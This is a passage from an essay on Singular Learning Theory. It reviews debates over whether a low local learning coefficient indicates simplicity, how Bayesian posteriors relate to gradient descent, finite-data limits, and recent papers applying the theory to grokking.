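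Hoogland tried to defend the link between a low coefficient and simplicity with the example of a small ReLU network with one input. The network's output is a line with several kinks. If two neighbouring segments line up, the kink between them disappears. This hidden kink can then slide along the combined segment, up to the next kink, without changing the function. A straighter line, which is a simpler function, therefore leaves the weights more freedom.

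Another reader made a similar argument about network size. If a network with three neurons generated the data, a network with four has one more than it needs and can divide the computation among its neurons in many ways. It would have fewer ways to do this if the data required all four.

These are good reasons to expect a link in neural networks, and Skalse said he believed there almost certainly was one. But he argued, correctly, that the link is an extra assumption about networks and doesn't follow from SLT. Researchers can test this assumption, for instance by solving Levine's problem about whether people can interpret the lowest-LLC networks for modular addition.

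Skalse's own explanation has a similar gap. He argues that a network's weights produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones, and that training works much like trying random weights until some fit the data. One commenter pointed out that the first claim holds for nearly any model. If a function takes up 1/1,024 of all the weight settings, anyone who knows the model can identify the function with about 10 bits, so the function can't be very complicated unless the model is.

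This holds for polynomials too, and some of those models generalize badly. It shows that complicated functions take up little of the parameter space. Explaining why networks work so well would require showing that the simple functions useful in practice take up much of their parameter space, and that this isn't true of other models. The commenter thought neither Skalse nor SLT had shown this.

So Skalse's argument works against the titles of those introductions and against anyone who treats a low LLC as a sign that a network has learned the right thing. A network that learned to move right instead of fetching the coin could have a very low LLC. The argument is much weaker against the three reviewed papers, which use the LLC to measure structure, not to explain why the structure is good.

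### The posterior and gradient descent

A more common objection is that gradient descent differs from sampling from the Bayesian posterior. Skalse didn't think this was a serious problem, because in experiments the two find much the same functions. Murfet had more reason to play the difference down, but thought it was bigger than Skalse did.

Vaintrob was more worried than either of them. In the same discussion he cited modular addition, where a network that can find the general rule sometimes memorizes the answers instead. He thought nobody could explain this without treating training and sampling as very different processes. Skalse disagreed, arguing that the posterior gives the memorizing solution some probability, so it should turn up now and then. He asked whether it turned up more often than the theory predicts.

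The question has a definite answer for any given network. If the memorizing solution has a free energy 20 higher than the general one, a posterior sampler should land on it about once in 485 million attempts. If one training run in ten ends there, training isn't sampling from the posterior. With a difference of 2, the sampler would land there about 12 per cent of the time, so one run in ten would be unsurprising.

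Bayesian learning and gradient descent differ even in simple cases. The two-weight network in the Iliad course learns its patterns in stages from small starting weights and almost all at once from large ones. A posterior has no starting weights, so it can't account for this difference. The objection that a theory of the posterior doesn't have to describe gradient descent is therefore logically correct.

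How much this matters depends on what a researcher wants from SLT. Predicting which solution training will reach requires a link between the posterior and gradient descent, and so far only experiments suggest one. Researchers can measure the LLC without that link, because the sampler can start from wherever training stopped, and the landscape around that point is the same whichever process led there. The reviewed papers can therefore be useful even if training turns out not to be very Bayesian, although their explanations of why a network moves from one stage to the next would then be more doubtful.

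### How much data is enough?

Skalse took the other gap, between finite and infinite data, more seriously. SLT's main theorems describe what happens as the number of examples approaches infinity, and he argued that generalization isn't mysterious in that limit. Classical learning theory already guarantees that any learner with limited capacity will generalize well if it fits enough data.

One reader objected that the classical guarantees are far too loose for real networks. Skalse's own example was a network with 500,000 weights trained on 50,000 images. The guarantees require many more examples than the network's classical capacity, which is usually at least about as large as its number of weights, so they give no information here. Skalse agreed, since he had meant only the limit of infinite data. Forré noted that SLT's formula has an advantage over the classical guarantees because it gives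 the average error instead of a bound on the worst case.

Skalse also doubted SLT's prediction that, where valleys of good solutions cross, the posterior should eventually concentrate near the crossing. He pointed out that this fails for the loss min(|x|, |y|), which is zero along both axes but has sharp creases that SLT's smoothness assumption rules out. With this loss, a small square around the crossing that covers 1 per cent of the possible settings contains about 10 per cent of the nearly optimal ones, however strictly "nearly optimal" is defined.

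With the smooth loss w₁²w₂², the same square around the crossing eventually contains most of the nearly optimal settings. It contains 18 per cent of them at the tolerance that corresponds to 10,000 examples, and it takes roughly 100 million examples to reach 55 per cent. So even where the theorem applies, somebody who studied only the most singular points would miss much of the posterior at many realistic dataset sizes.

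Murfet replied that nobody can settle by theory alone whether the limit is a good guide. The free energy formula had worked surprisingly well with fairly little data in the toy model of superposition, but he didn't know whether it would do so for large language models. Vaintrob was more optimistic about this than about gradient descent, and thought realistic networks have enough data for approximate singularities to show up in measurements. He advised everyone to rely more on experiments and less on competing theories, and said SLT researchers had recently begun to do so.

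### Who else has taken it up

Skalse ended his post by suggesting that SLT might explain grokking well. Some researchers outside the founding group have since tried to use it to explain grokking.

In *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) study quadratic networks, whose neurons square their inputs. They treat grokking as a move between two regions of weights, one that memorizes and one that generalizes. Once both regions fit the training data almost perfectly, their losses are nearly equal, and the posterior should favour the one with the lower LLC. If that is the region that generalizes, SLT gives a reason for the network to end up there.

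The theory can indicate which solution should prevail but not how many training steps that will take, because the posterior doesn't change while training continues on the same examples.

Lakkapragada (2025), a statistician at Yale, tested whether the rate at which networks cross between solutions depends on SLT's free energy in a way similar to the Arrhenius law in chemistry. That law relates the speed of a reaction to the energy barrier that molecules have to cross. Each time the barrier rises by one unit of thermal energy, the reaction becomes about 2.7 times slower. Lakkapragada used a grokking network and the toy model of superposition. The test is useful because it could fail and because it directly addresses the gap between the posterior and training.

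Both projects address problems similar to those the founding group had already studied. They do more to extend the theory than to check the original experiments, which still need replicating.

There are also signs of interest among students. LOGML, a London summer school on geometry and machine learning, has had a project on SLT, and its page includes the name of one of Cullen's co-authors. If this is the same person, the summer school may have helped bring about the paper. That would be an example of recruitment through an academic event that the safety community did not run.

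Interpretability researchers have accepted SLT more readily than deep learning theorists have. Hoogland and Murfet co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 survey with many contributors. Their inclusion shows that leading interpretability researchers regard them as colleagues, but the survey isn't an independent assessment of SLT because they helped write it. Levine's survey for mathematicians is better evidence, since he did not develop the theory but based two of his eight open problems on it.

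In the discussion of Skalse's post, Murfet wrote that SLT was basically unknown among deep learning theorists, and Skalse called it fairly obscure in academia. The papers at AISTATS and ICLR have probably made it better known since then. But Simon, Kunin and colleagues want a theory of how weights move during training. Theorists who share that aim will want to know what SLT can predict about gradient descent, and for now the best evidence comes from small networks.
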